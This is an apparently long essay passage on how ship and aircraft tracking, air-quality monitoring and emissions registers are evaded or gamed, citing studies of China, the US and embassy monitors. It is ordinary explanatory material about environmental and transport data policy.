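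A boat's home government may see its confidential VMS signal, but the country whose waters it enters usually can't. This is a problem off Argentina and West Africa, where Welch's hot spots consist largely of foreign fleets. Some governments have begun to publish VMS data, but Indonesia, one of the first to do so, stopped in 2020, which removed a large block of fishing from the public map. Kroodsma and colleagues suggest publishing positions after a delay, with exceptions for waters with pirates or political unrest. A delay would protect a trawler's current fishing spot and still leave a record for inspectors and scientists, but it would do less to protect grounds that are good every year.

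### China's shore stations in 2021

Coverage can also collapse while ships keep transmitting. In the autumn of 2021, the number of positions from shore receivers in China fell by nearly 90% within a few weeks, according to an analyst at the data firm VesselsValue quoted in The Loadstar. Chinese companies that ran the receivers had stopped selling the data abroad, and The Maritime Executive's *New Data Law Cuts Off Access to Chinese AIS Tracking* (2021) noted that ships had not turned off their sets.

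The trigger seems to have been China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November. The law contained no specific guidance on shipping data, according to Maritime Professional's *Chinese Data Law Adds to Global Shipping Disruption* (2021), and Lloyd's List reported that the companies feared breaking it by accident. They had further reason for caution when, on the same day, Chinese state media warned that intelligence from AIS stations in Guangdong province "endangers China's economic security", as Daily Maverick recounted. The government made no official statement, so it is impossible to say how much of the cut-off was due to policy and how much to nervousness. The same difficulty arises with other Chinese databases that have closed to foreigners.

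The companies were neither the subjects of the data nor its final publishers, and the shipowners had no say. To foreign users, though, the result looked much the same as if thousands of crews had decided to hide their positions. Satellites could still pick up signals from ships off China, but they work poorly over crowded coastal waters. Coverage fell while importers were trying to track congestion at Chinese ports.

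### Aircraft and official opt-outs

Aircraft broadcast their positions through a similar system called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). Each aircraft determines its position by satellite navigation and transmits it roughly every half-second, along with its altitude, speed and a code that identifies the airframe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B in most busy American airspace since January 2020. Anyone can receive the signals with cheap equipment and use the code to find the aircraft's registration number and, through the FAA's public registry, its registered owner. Many owners register through trusts or shell companies, but enthusiasts often work out who is behind them.

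A pilot, unlike a ship's master, has no general right to stop transmitting for security reasons, so owners who disliked being watched put pressure on the publisher. Before ADS-B became common, flight-tracking websites relied on traffic data from the FAA, and the National Business Aviation Association, a lobby for corporate aviation, ran a programme that let owners hide their aircraft from those sites without giving a reason. The news organisation ProPublica requested the list of hidden aircraft, and in 2010 a federal judge rejected the association's attempt to keep it secret. In 2011 the Department of Transportation restricted the programme to owners with a genuine security concern. Owners' groups sued, and Congress restored the old arrangement before the end of the year.

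That episode is a missed opportunity for research. For a few months the government published flights it had previously withheld, while air traffic controllers collected the same data as before. Comparing how the affected jets flew before and after the change could isolate the effect of publicity, as the *Newsday* lawsuit did for surgeons.

The FAA now runs two programmes meant to keep aircraft from being tracked publicly while leaving official monitoring intact. Under Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD), an owner can ask the agency either to leave an aircraft out of the data it supplies to outsiders or to bar recipients from showing the aircraft to the public. The Privacy ICAO Address programme gives an aircraft a temporary identification code that the public registry does not link to its owner. Controllers still see the aircraft in both cases.

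LADD binds only companies that take the FAA's data. Large trackers such as FlightAware and Flightradar24 honour it. ADS-B Exchange, which Dan Streufert founded in 2016, built its map from the receivers of volunteers around the world and refused to hide any aircraft. Jack Sweeney, a Florida student, used its data to run a Twitter account that reported the movements of Elon Musk's jet. Musk offered him $5,000 to stop, and Sweeney declined. When the jet began using a temporary code, Sweeney could still identify it, which is not difficult if an aircraft keeps flying between the same airports. Twitter suspended the account in December 2022, after Musk had bought the company. Sweeney then opened another Twitter account that reported each flight 24 hours late.

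Some owners changed how they travelled. Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods group LVMH, said in October 2022 that the company had sold its jet because of accounts that tracked private jets. He said he now rented aircraft so that nobody could see where he went. The tracked jet's flights and emissions fell to zero, but his own flying may not have changed.

Unfiltered trackers are vulnerable because they depend on volunteers. When the aviation data company Jetnet bought ADS-B Exchange in January 2023, some volunteers expected the new owner to start hiding aircraft and moved their receivers to rival networks. The site said it would remain unfiltered. Owners' groups then focused on the registry, which every tracker needs to identify an aircraft's owner. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to let private owners withhold their details from the public, and in March 2025 the agency began accepting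 online requests to withhold names and addresses. Old copies of the registry still circulate, and the registration number must stay painted on the aircraft.

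## Air-quality monitors

Local officials usually run the monitors that measure a city's air, and higher levels of government judge them on the readings. The local government is therefore the subject of the data, even though the pollution comes from factories and cars. It can clean the air, clean it only while a monitor is sampling, switch the monitor off on bad days, or change the numbers. Satellites provide an independent measurement, as they do for ships that turn off their transmitters, so researchers can often tell these responses apart.

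### Cleaner air one day in six

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on outdoor pollution, and state and local agencies run the monitors used to check whether each county meets them. From 2001 to 2013, the main limit for PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. A county over the limit is classed as "nonattainment". Its factories face more inspections and larger fines, new plants must install the cleanest technology whatever it costs, and the area can lose its federal highway money if the violation continues.

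Most particle monitors of that period drew air through a filter that a technician had to collect and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site and sampling every sixth day cost $21,000, so it let many sites use the less frequent schedule. These sites all follow the same calendar, which the EPA posts on its website before the year begins.

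Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, examined the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. He used satellite readings of aerosol, a measure of how much sunlight airborne particles block, for the ten-kilometre squares around 1,193 of these sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Hardly anything else runs on a six-day cycle, and weekends fall on every position in the cycle in turn, so a plain comparison of monitored and unmonitored days should show no difference unless someone is responding to the monitoring schedule.

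The air held 1.6% less aerosol on monitored days than on unmonitored days, which is roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Aerosol levels did not differ detectably among the five unmonitored days, and there was no gap around sites that sampled every day. The satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, so it would miss pollution cuts made later in the day. It also measures aerosol in the whole column of air rather than at ground level.

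The gap averaged 1.6% but varied widely. It was over 7% when a county's PM2.5 had exceeded 15 micrograms in the previous month, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. If ground-level pollution moved in proportion to the satellite measure, a county with a 7% gap all year could record an average of 15 when the true average was about 15.9. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have dirty air, a history of nonattainment and many jobs in mining or wood products. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, the lowest rate among the polluting manufacturers Zou examined, and can move a day's work to another day more easily than a coal power station that runs around the clock.

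Zou also followed 490 places where the authorities had retired a one-in-six-day monitor, using the calendar to identify the days it would have sampled. While the monitors operated, pollution was 2.1% lower on sampling days than on other days. After they were retired, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days that would have been sampled and barely changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut back on monitored days without polluting more on the others to compensate, so the air really was slightly cleaner one day in six. This is still gaming, because the published figure is meant to represent the whole year.

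Factories rarely see last month's monitor results and would struggle to coordinate with one another, so Zou suspected local governments. They can issue "Action Day" advisories, which ask residents to drive less and save energy when forecasters expect bad air. Among 6,232 advisories in areas with about half the US population, an advisory was 10% more likely to begin on a monitoring day than on other days. The difference is only about 100 extra advisories in ten years, too few to explain much of the gap, but it is a rare direct sign that officials time their actions to the monitoring schedule.

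More frequent sampling seems to help. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at such sites when no daily monitor was nearby. Random sampling days would be harder to organise because staff have to visit the filters, and officials who knew the dates in advance might pass them on.

### Monitors that stop before bad days

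Officials cannot exploit the sampling schedule of a monitor that samples every day, but the monitor can still miss days. The EPA generally accepts a monitor's record if it has at least 75% of the scheduled data in each quarter. The agency leaves the missing days out of the average, which amounts to assuming that the air on those days was typical.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) open *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* with a suspicious gap in pollution data. On 9 September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge from Fort Lee, New Jersey, as political revenge, in what became known as Bridgegate. A PM2.5 monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around the traffic jams that followed, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The monitor stopped on 6 September, three days before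 the lanes closed, so the case is a poor example of someone reacting to traffic, though a person who knew of the plan could have acted early.

To avoid relying on one incident, Mu and colleagues studied 21 pollution alerts issued in Jersey City between 2007 and 2014. Local agencies base these alerts on their own forecasts, so officials expected bad air when they issued one. The researchers measured the monitor's capture rate, the share of scheduled days on which it produced data. For each alert, they compared the average rate over the seven days centred on the alert with the average for the days between 11 and 30 days away on either side. The rate was 10 percentage points lower around alerts, against a normal level of 88%. On the alert day and the day before, it was nearly 29 points lower.

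With only 21 alerts, the drop could have been luck. The researchers therefore assigned the alerts to random dates, at least a month from any real alert, and recalculated the difference. They did this 5,000 times, and only 1.4% of the random versions produced a change as large as the real one in either direction.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 daily monitors in 167 counties, covering six pollutants from 2004 to 2015. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would flag about 68 monitors. The test flagged about 159 (11.7%), and the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts rather than more. Roughly two in five of the flagged monitors could therefore be false alarms, so a flag is only a reason to look at a monitor. The geographical pattern is stronger evidence. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, and in the Phoenix area the test flagged 23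 of 86. Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flags.

EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation to Mu and colleagues: agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. This would fit the drop in capture rates that begins a few days before the alert. But monitors in nonattainment counties were over 50% more likely to be flagged than those elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason for maintenance to depend on a county's legal status. Machine-learning models also failed to predict the missing days from the weather, which suggests that storms or heat did not cause the outages.

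Whatever the motive, the published average is too low. Using readings from nearby monitors and models based partly on satellite data, the researchers estimated that PM2.5 at the flagged monitors exceeded 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days and the daily limit of 35 on 2.7%. At the other monitors, PM2.5 levels were similar on missing and recorded days.

As a remedy, the EPA could use the same estimates to fill each gap with its best guess of the true value. An agency would then gain nothing by failing to report on a bad day, because the EPA would treat missing data as a sceptical audience treats silence in the unravelling argument. However, monitors within 20 miles could supply only 39% of the missing PM2.5 values, and the models that cover every day are more complicated, which makes them easier for a county to dispute.

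### Blue-sky days in China

China's central government began requiring 113 cities to disclose previously secret air-quality data in 1998, weekly at first and daily from 2000. Cities reported an air pollution index from 0 to 500, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". The government used the count to inform the public and to grade city officials, whose promotion depended partly on their environmental record.

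From 2006 to 2010, air quality earned a city up to 20 points in its annual environmental assessment. A city whose share of blue-sky days, p, was between 30% and 85% received

20 × (p − 30%)/55%

points, and a city above 85% received all 20. One more blue-sky day was thus worth about a tenth of a point. Lowering a day's index from 101 to 100 earned as much as lowering it from 200 to 100, and lowering it from 200 to 101 earned nothing. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* describes a further prize, a "model city" award that required at least 80% blue-sky days from 2003 and 85% from 2007.

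Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested whether cities had altered their readings to get under the limit. They obtained unpublished daily concentrations of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) for 2001 to 2010, and compared how often each city's readings fell just below and just above the blue-sky limit. A city can produce a cluster of days below the limit without falsifying data, by closing factories when its annual target is at risk. But the weather makes it almost impossible to steer a whole city's daily average to an exact value, so honest readings should become gradually less frequent across the limit. A sudden drop in frequency just above it suggests that someone changed the numbers.

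The published index is less suitable for this test because it converts concentrations to points at a rate that changes at certain values, which can create steps even in unmanipulated data. Ghanem and Zhang therefore used the concentrations.

Researchers found a suspicious jump in the distribution of reported PM10 readings at the limit in 61 of 111 Chinese cities, when chance would produce about six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among them, but Shanghai was not. The researchers found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. PM10 caused about 74% of the days that missed the limit, so officials had little to gain by altering the other two. When the researchers matched similar cities and compared their reports in similar weather, the signs of manipulation were strongest on days with little wind and good visibility, when residents would find it hard to notice a false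 reading just under the limit.

A step in the distribution at the limit shows that a city altered some readings, but not how many. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, estimated that manipulation accounted for between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year. Both methods look for manipulation near the limit, so they would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, which would shift the whole distribution without creating a step.

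### Automating the readings

A change in China's monitoring system soon made it possible to detect that kind of deduction. Before 2012, local environmental bureaus collected and submitted the data without outside checks. They could leave out the worst hours, since a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of data, or write down a lower figure. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected the stations to a national system that sent hourly readings to Beijing and published them at the same time. Software flagged any station whose readings differed from its neighbours', and a daily average now needed 20 hours of data. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same.

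In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared PM10 reports from just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring in 123 cities with 654 stations. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. Satellite readings of aerosol and readings from the monitors at five US diplomatic posts in China did not jump, so the air had not changed and the old reports had been too low.

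Local officials had some choice over when to switch and might have picked a clean season to hide the jump. But the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited until the central government's deadline. Reported levels were still higher up to a year later. The researchers found that the stricter rule on hours of data could not explain the rise, and that readings no longer clustered below official thresholds.

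Of the 74 cities with records complete enough to test separately, 33 showed a clear jump, and in 12 it exceeded 75 micrograms. Underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger evidence of manipulation in richer ones. Their statistic shows how confident one can be that a step exists at the limit, while the jump at automation measures the size of the total understatement. The results may differ because richer cities moved days slightly over the limit to just below it while poorer ones lowered most readings substantially, but neither study tested this.

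Automation protects a reading after the instrument takes it, but officials can still interfere with the air that reaches the instrument. In October 2016, police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors and other sabotage, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). That December, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

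The central government later handed the stations to outside firms, which it assigned to cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) found that these firms then became 16.6 percentage points more likely to win other contracts from the cities they monitored, on a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, reported PM2.5 fell by 6%, while satellite measures did not change. That fall is much smaller than the 35% jump at automation, so the reform seems to have kept most of its benefit, but the firms now had a reason to please city officials.

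### Penalties or publicity?

Most of these readings are public and can also lead to penalties, so the effects of publication and penalties are hard to separate. In the American cases, the evidence points mainly to penalties. Zou looked at more than 800 sites that sample hazardous air pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but whose readings face no legal limits. He found no gap in pollution around them between sampling days and other days. The comparison isn't perfect, because many hazardous pollutants are gases that an aerosol reading would miss, but a factory that slowed production for the day would usually emit fewer particles too.

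In nonattainment areas, a new plant must pay existing polluters to reduce their emissions, and the price of these reductions reflects the cost of compliance. Mu and colleagues found that suspicious shutdowns were concentrated where this price was in the middle or top third. This is a sharper clue because a state official trying to attract a factory has reason to know the price, while a resident checking the air quality on a phone does not.

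If the EPA had still announced its sampling days but kept every measurement confidential, officials would have had the same reason to arrange clean air on those days. The one-in-six-day gap is therefore mostly a monitoring effect, made possible by publishing the schedule rather than the readings.

In China, the prospect of promotion seems to have mattered. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that officials young enough to be promoted drove the rise in contracts, and found no such effect among those aged 58 or over. Publicity alone would not obviously produce that difference, since officials of any age face angry residents when the published air quality is bad. There is no clean comparison for the earlier manipulation of blue-sky days. The central government had ranked cities since 1989 but kept daily readings secret until the disclosure rules of 1998 to 2000, and Ghanem and Zhang's data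 begin in 2001. Nobody has shown whether cities falsified less when only the central government could see the figures.

After monitoring was automated, the central government and the public both began receiving the same hourly readings. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for anti-haze masks tripled after the switch and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Residents may have learned that their air was worse than officials had admitted, or responded to the news coverage that came with the new system.

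### Monitors that outsiders ran

The best evidence on the effect of publicity without penalties comes from monitors that city officials did not control. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a PM2.5 monitor and began posting its readings on Twitter every hour. China did not publish PM2.5 at the time, and the embassy's readings usually looked worse than the official index. In November 2010 the account described Beijing's air as "Crazy Bad", a label its programmers had written as a joke for readings they never expected to see. Residents noticed, and pressure grew for better official data. The US later installed monitors at more than 50 other diplomatic posts.

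An embassy with an air-quality monitor can only inform people; it cannot fine a factory or deny a mayor promotion. City officials cannot edit the readings or switch off the monitor, so they can improve the figures only by cleaning the air, at least around the embassy.

Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, used satellite estimates of PM2.5 to test whether monitors at US embassies reduced air pollution. Their data covered 466 cities in 136 countries, and 50 of those cities, in 36 countries, received a monitor. They compared pollution before and after installation with the trend in cities without a monitor, and estimated that a monitor reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. The reduction grew over time. They valued the resulting fall in early deaths at $127 million a year for the median city in 2019, assuming that only people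 within ten kilometres of the embassy benefited.

This is the strongest case so far in which publishing a figure improved the thing it measured, but it assumes that embassy cities would otherwise have followed the same path as the others. The State Department did not choose its cities at random, and a city that was becoming richer, or whose residents were growing impatient with smog, might have cleaned up anyway. The gradually widening gap could reflect a slow change in policy or two groups of cities that were already diverging.

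Jha and La Nauze found some support in the State Department's accounts. The department pays diplomats extra for serving in places with poor living conditions, including dirty air. Hasan and Myllyvirta, in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, an analysis from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, report that these payments fell at posts with monitors relative to comparable posts without them. The median embassy saved $33,971 a year, and a monitor cost $9,712.

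How the readings led to cleaner air is less certain. An economist told the journalist Chana Schoenberger that greater awareness had presumably prompted local officials to act. In China, publicity seems to have worked partly through penalties. Public doubts about the official readings helped persuade the government to tighten its standards in 2012 and automate its monitoring network, and local officials then had to answer to Beijing for the more accurate readings. The effect attributed to the embassy readings may therefore partly reflect regulations that the publicity prompted.

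The embassy readings also let outsiders check official figures. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a study that used data from 2015 to 2017, after automation, and found statistically significant differences between local-government stations and US diplomatic monitors in five large Chinese cities. Embassy monitors and city stations are in different neighbourhoods, so a steady difference between their readings could be real. This makes the study weaker evidence than the sudden jump that Greenstone and colleagues found.

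### The end of the embassy feed

On 4 March 2025 the readings from US embassy monitors disappeared from AirNow, the US government website that published them. The State Department blamed "funding constraints" and told embassies to keep their monitors running. A former US climate official called the cost of maintaining the system trivial. OpenAQ, a non-profit that gathers air-quality data, had counted 70 active monitors in 50 countries that January. According to Hasan and Myllyvirta, six countries lost their only public source of air-quality data.

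Researchers also lost access to the data. Achanta and Aung (2025), in *Air quality indicators*, used embassy readings to study the health effects of cleaner air in five Indian megacities during the Covid-19 restrictions. The *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* accepted their paper, then withdrew the acceptance because the raw data were no longer public. *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, a 2026 review, still lists the public feed as discontinued.

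As with the Chinese shore stations that stopped sharing ships' positions, coverage collapsed even though the subjects had no part in the decision. The shutdown could settle some of the doubts about Jha and La Nauze's estimate. If the embassies did keep their monitors running, only publication stopped, which isolates the effect of publicity. Satellites still observe the same cities, and if they show pollution rising in places that lost their only public readings, relative to places with good monitors of their own, the case for publicity becomes much stronger. If nothing changes, either the embassy monitors never had much effect or the improvements they prompted have lasted.

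## Emissions from factories and oil fields

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public US register in which factories declare how much of each toxic chemical they release in a year. Unlike readings from the country's air-quality monitors, these figures have no penalties attached. The inventory sets no limits on releases, so any effect it has must come from making factories count their releases and letting outsiders read the results.

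### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. According to EPA's *1998 Toxics Release Inventory* (2018), the law was meant to help communities prepare for such accidents and to tell them about toxic releases nearby. Lawmakers added the inventory late and with little notice, as Graham and Miller (2001) recount in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*. It covers routine releases, most of them legal. The EPA and most environmental groups showed little interest, because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

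Under the original rules, a manufacturer had to file if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It filed separately for each chemical at each site. The law doesn't require a plant to measure its emissions. The plant can estimate them by subtracting the amount of the chemical in its products from the amount it bought, or by multiplying its output by a standard emission rate for its type of equipment, and it can change its method from one year to the next.

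In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. The companies' first filings totaled 2.7 billion pounds.

Reported releases then fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only the industries and chemicals that the inventory covered throughout. They fell by 37% in the first five years and 10% in the next five. Releases to air fell by 61% over the whole period. Journalists and campaigners used the data to list the worst polluters, and Graham and Miller describe executives whose overriding aim was to get off the list before the next edition. Companies could do that within a year by cleaning equipment more carefully or substituting one solvent for another. The lists ranked companies by the weight of their releases, however, so a plant gained as much from cutting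 a pound of a mild irritant as from cutting a pound of a carcinogen, and it could also switch to a chemical that the inventory didn't list.

Share prices give some evidence that publication mattered. James Hamilton, a political scientist, found in 1995 that companies named in the first data release lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 firms with the worst share-price reactions later cut their releases more than others in their industries. Their comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of publicity, though a firm that surprised investors with a very high figure may also have had more waste that was cheap to eliminate.

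Much of the national decline had other causes. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to surface water. One had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 also brought new controls on toxic air pollution. The inventory's alarming first totals had helped build support for those amendments, so publicity may have worked partly through regulation, as it did after the US embassy's readings in Beijing.

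There was also no confidential phase to compare with the public one. Many managers had never added up their company's releases before the law required it, and some may have cut waste simply because they saw how much material they were throwing away. The inventory data cannot separate this monitoring effect from the publicity effect, because both began with the first filings.

### Reductions on paper

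The reported fall also depends on how plants calculated their figures. *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) described a telephone survey that asked facilities to explain their figures. Half of the waste reductions reported between 1991 and 1994 were "paper changes", according to Graham and Miller's summary (Catherine Miller worked on both articles). A plant might report that it recycled a solvent on site one year, then decide the next year that the same pipes and tanks were "in-process recovery", which it didn't have to report. The EPA's instructions did not define the term, so the plant was free to choose.

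That half cannot be subtracted from the 46% decline, because the survey covered waste, most of which plants recycle or treat, while the 46% covers only the roughly one-tenth that they release. The years also differ. Changes on paper could also raise the reported figures. In 1994 the paper industry adopted new estimating methods that multiplied some mills' reported methanol emissions by ten. Other plants had started with deliberately cautious, high estimates and later replaced them with measurements, so their reported figures fell suddenly without any change at the plant or any intent to mislead.

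Independent measurements are a better check on reported emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that large reported drops in air emissions did not always match similar drops in concentrations at EPA monitors. The monitors also pick up pollution from cars and small businesses, which could have hidden some real reductions at factories.

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. Many sets of numbers that span a wide range follow Benford's law, under which the share of figures beginning with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Where the monitor readings had this pattern, the plants' filings should have had it too. The filings for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. The test suggests that plants reported inaccurate estimates, but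 it cannot show which plants did so or whether their figures were too low, and honest guesses in round numbers can also fail it.

Outsiders can judge roughly whether an aluminium smelter's filing is plausible. Smelters use carbon electrodes made from coke and pitch, which give off polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes several carcinogens. The amount depends heavily on the smelter's technology and output. Dinah Koehler and John Spengler's 2007 case study of the industry, subtitled "Fact or fiction?", cast doubt on how far the industry's filings could be trusted. The study covers only one industry and has no unpublished filings for comparison, so it cannot show that publicity caused any errors.

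Other registers have similar problems. *The Australian National Pollutant Inventory Fails to Fulfil Its Legislated Goals* (Cooper, Green and Meissner, 2017) found that the public estimates for Australia's largest sources of airborne lead were inaccurate. The European Environment Agency reported in 2014 that some facilities had understated or omitted emissions, according to the review *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone*. In the United States, *Who's Counting?*, a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, argued that the inventory greatly understates petrochemical emissions and cited studies by Texas's regulator.

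Some errors make the subject look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated a hot spot of cancer-causing air that the EPA's public data showed in Portland and found that it did not exist. Companies that fail to report seem to matter less for the totals. When Minnesota went looking for such companies, John Brehm and James Hamilton found that they tended to be small polluters.

### Greenhouse gases before and after publication

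The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program allows a better test, because the EPA collected data for some time before it published any. Congress funded the programme's development in 2008. Facilities began measuring on 1 January 2010 and sent in their first reports by 30 September 2011, and the EPA published them on 11 January 2012. Most sites must report if their annual emissions have the same warming effect as at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The programme covers about 8,000 facilities, which produce roughly half of American emissions, but does not limit what they emit.

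In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) compared American industrial sites with Canadian ones, whose emissions had been public since 2004. The two countries' emissions moved together from 2010 to 2011 and diverged once the American data came out. By the end of 2013, American sites had cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian sites, after allowing for differences between industries and for gas prices. The cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily move production abroad, such as cement. A fall within two years is plausible because some improvements are quick. One army arsenal in New York State, for example, cut a boiler's emissions by 4% with new controls and sensors that took three days to install.

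Tomar then tried to separate the effect of monitoring from that of publicity. No carbon dioxide reports existed for 2008 and 2009, but many sites had reported carbon monoxide. A given fuel burned under the same conditions produces the two gases in a constant ratio, so Tomar used the carbon monoxide figures to estimate the missing years. Estimated emissions did not change detectably in 2010 and 2011, when only the EPA could see the reports, but fell 11.2% after publication.

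This is among the clearest evidence of a publicity effect on emissions, although it has weaknesses. Companies had known since April 2009 that the EPA meant to publish the figures, so any response in 2010 and 2011 could include early preparation for publicity. The estimates explain only 42% of the variation in reported emissions. The effect in those two years could be anywhere from a 3.1% fall to an 11% rise, so a small monitoring effect is possible. The same plants also reported the carbon monoxide figures, so these aren't an independent measurement, though a plant wishing to deceive would have had to falsify both sets of reports.

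Other factories seem to have been the audience that mattered. After publication, the spread of emissions within an industry fell by 20% to 31%. Sites with high emissions for their output later made larger cuts, and this pattern appeared only when Tomar ranked sites using data that their peers could already see. Cuts were about 5% larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation, which suggests that managers worried about future rules. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The EPA had not punished anyone for breaking the reporting rules.

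### Moving emissions to plants that don't report

Tomar left out power plants because they already had detailed reporting duties. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied them for the same reason in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. Regulators already had the plants' emissions data, and anyone willing to clean up the government's older data could work out the figures. The EPA then put the larger plants on a searchable map, so any effect would come from making already public information more prominent.

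| | Tomar | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites studied | American industrial sites other than power plants | American power plants |
| Comparison group | Canadian sites | American plants outside the programme |
| Period | 2010–2013 | 2004–2018 |
| Emissions public before 2012? | Mostly not | Yes, but harder to use |
| What they measured | Total emissions | Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity |
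| Estimated change | 7.9% fall | 7.1% fall |

The estimated fall in power-plant emissions shrinks to about 4% when emissions are calculated from the fuel burned instead of taken from the plants' reports. Emissions fell more at plants owned by large companies in the S&P 500 stock index. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of pressure from shareholders, though Tomar found that shareholders had little influence elsewhere.

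Yang and colleagues also found that when companies had plants both inside and outside the programme, emissions per unit of electricity at the plants that did not report rose by 25% to 56% relative to those of companies with no reporting plants. These figures are logarithmic coefficients, equivalent to rises of about 28% and 74%. Across each company's whole set of plants, they found no significant fall. They concluded that companies had moved emissions to plants that did not report, a form of gaming in which each published figure can be accurate.

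The shift may be real, but its size is doubtful. Suppose a company runs a reporting plant that generates one million megawatt-hours a year and a small unreported plant that generates 20,000, and both emit 2,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A 7% cut at the large plant lowers emissions by 140 million pounds. A 56% rise at the small one adds 22.4 million, which offsets only about a sixth of that cut. The unreported plants would have to generate much more power to offset it completely. The company-wide estimates are also imprecise, so the lack of a significant fall does not establish that the two changes cancelled out.

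Emissions per unit of electricity can rise without a transfer of production. A small plant that runs only at peak demand burns more fuel per unit when it starts and stops often. Large and small plants also faced different pressures over these years. Natural gas became cheap, and a federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions, issued in December 2011, applied only to coal and oil units above 25 megawatts. Yang and colleagues found that local air-quality limits did not explain their results, and that coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely than others to switch their main fuel. They argue that cheap gas cannot explain why plants just above the reporting threshold would switch more than plants just below it. That argument would be stronger if they had compared only plants close to the threshold.

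Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied whole companies and found that those in the programme reduced their carbon intensity (emissions for a given amount of business) more than other companies did, but did not reduce their absolute emissions by more. A growing company can lower its intensity while its emissions stay level, so how successful the programme appears depends on which figure readers use.

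Coverage also changes as sites' emissions fall or rise. A site may stop reporting after five years below 25,000 tonnes, or three years below 15,000. Tomar found that sites that eventually left the programme had cut their emissions by about a third, while later entrants' emissions had risen by about 10%. A site can therefore leave because it has reduced its emissions, not because it wants to hide a bad figure. A total based only on current filers would omit some of the sites that improved most.

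### When the publisher wants to stop

In September 2025, the EPA proposed that 46 of the programme's 47 source categories stop reporting after submitting their 2024 data, arguing in *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) that no law required it to collect figures outside the oil and gas industry. E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026) explained that Congress had mandated oil and gas reporting in 2022, then in 2025 suspended that requirement until 2034.

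The EPA has not made the repeal final, but it has already delayed the 2025 data. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the reporting deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026. On 14 October the agency moved it again, to 10 March 2027, this time without first asking for public comment. It said it needed to consider more than 50,000 comments on the repeal and that its electronic filing system would not be ready, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). Two environmental groups sued on 22 October. The 2026 data are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the 2025 data, so the EPA will soon have to decide on the repeal, collect both years of data or grant another delay.

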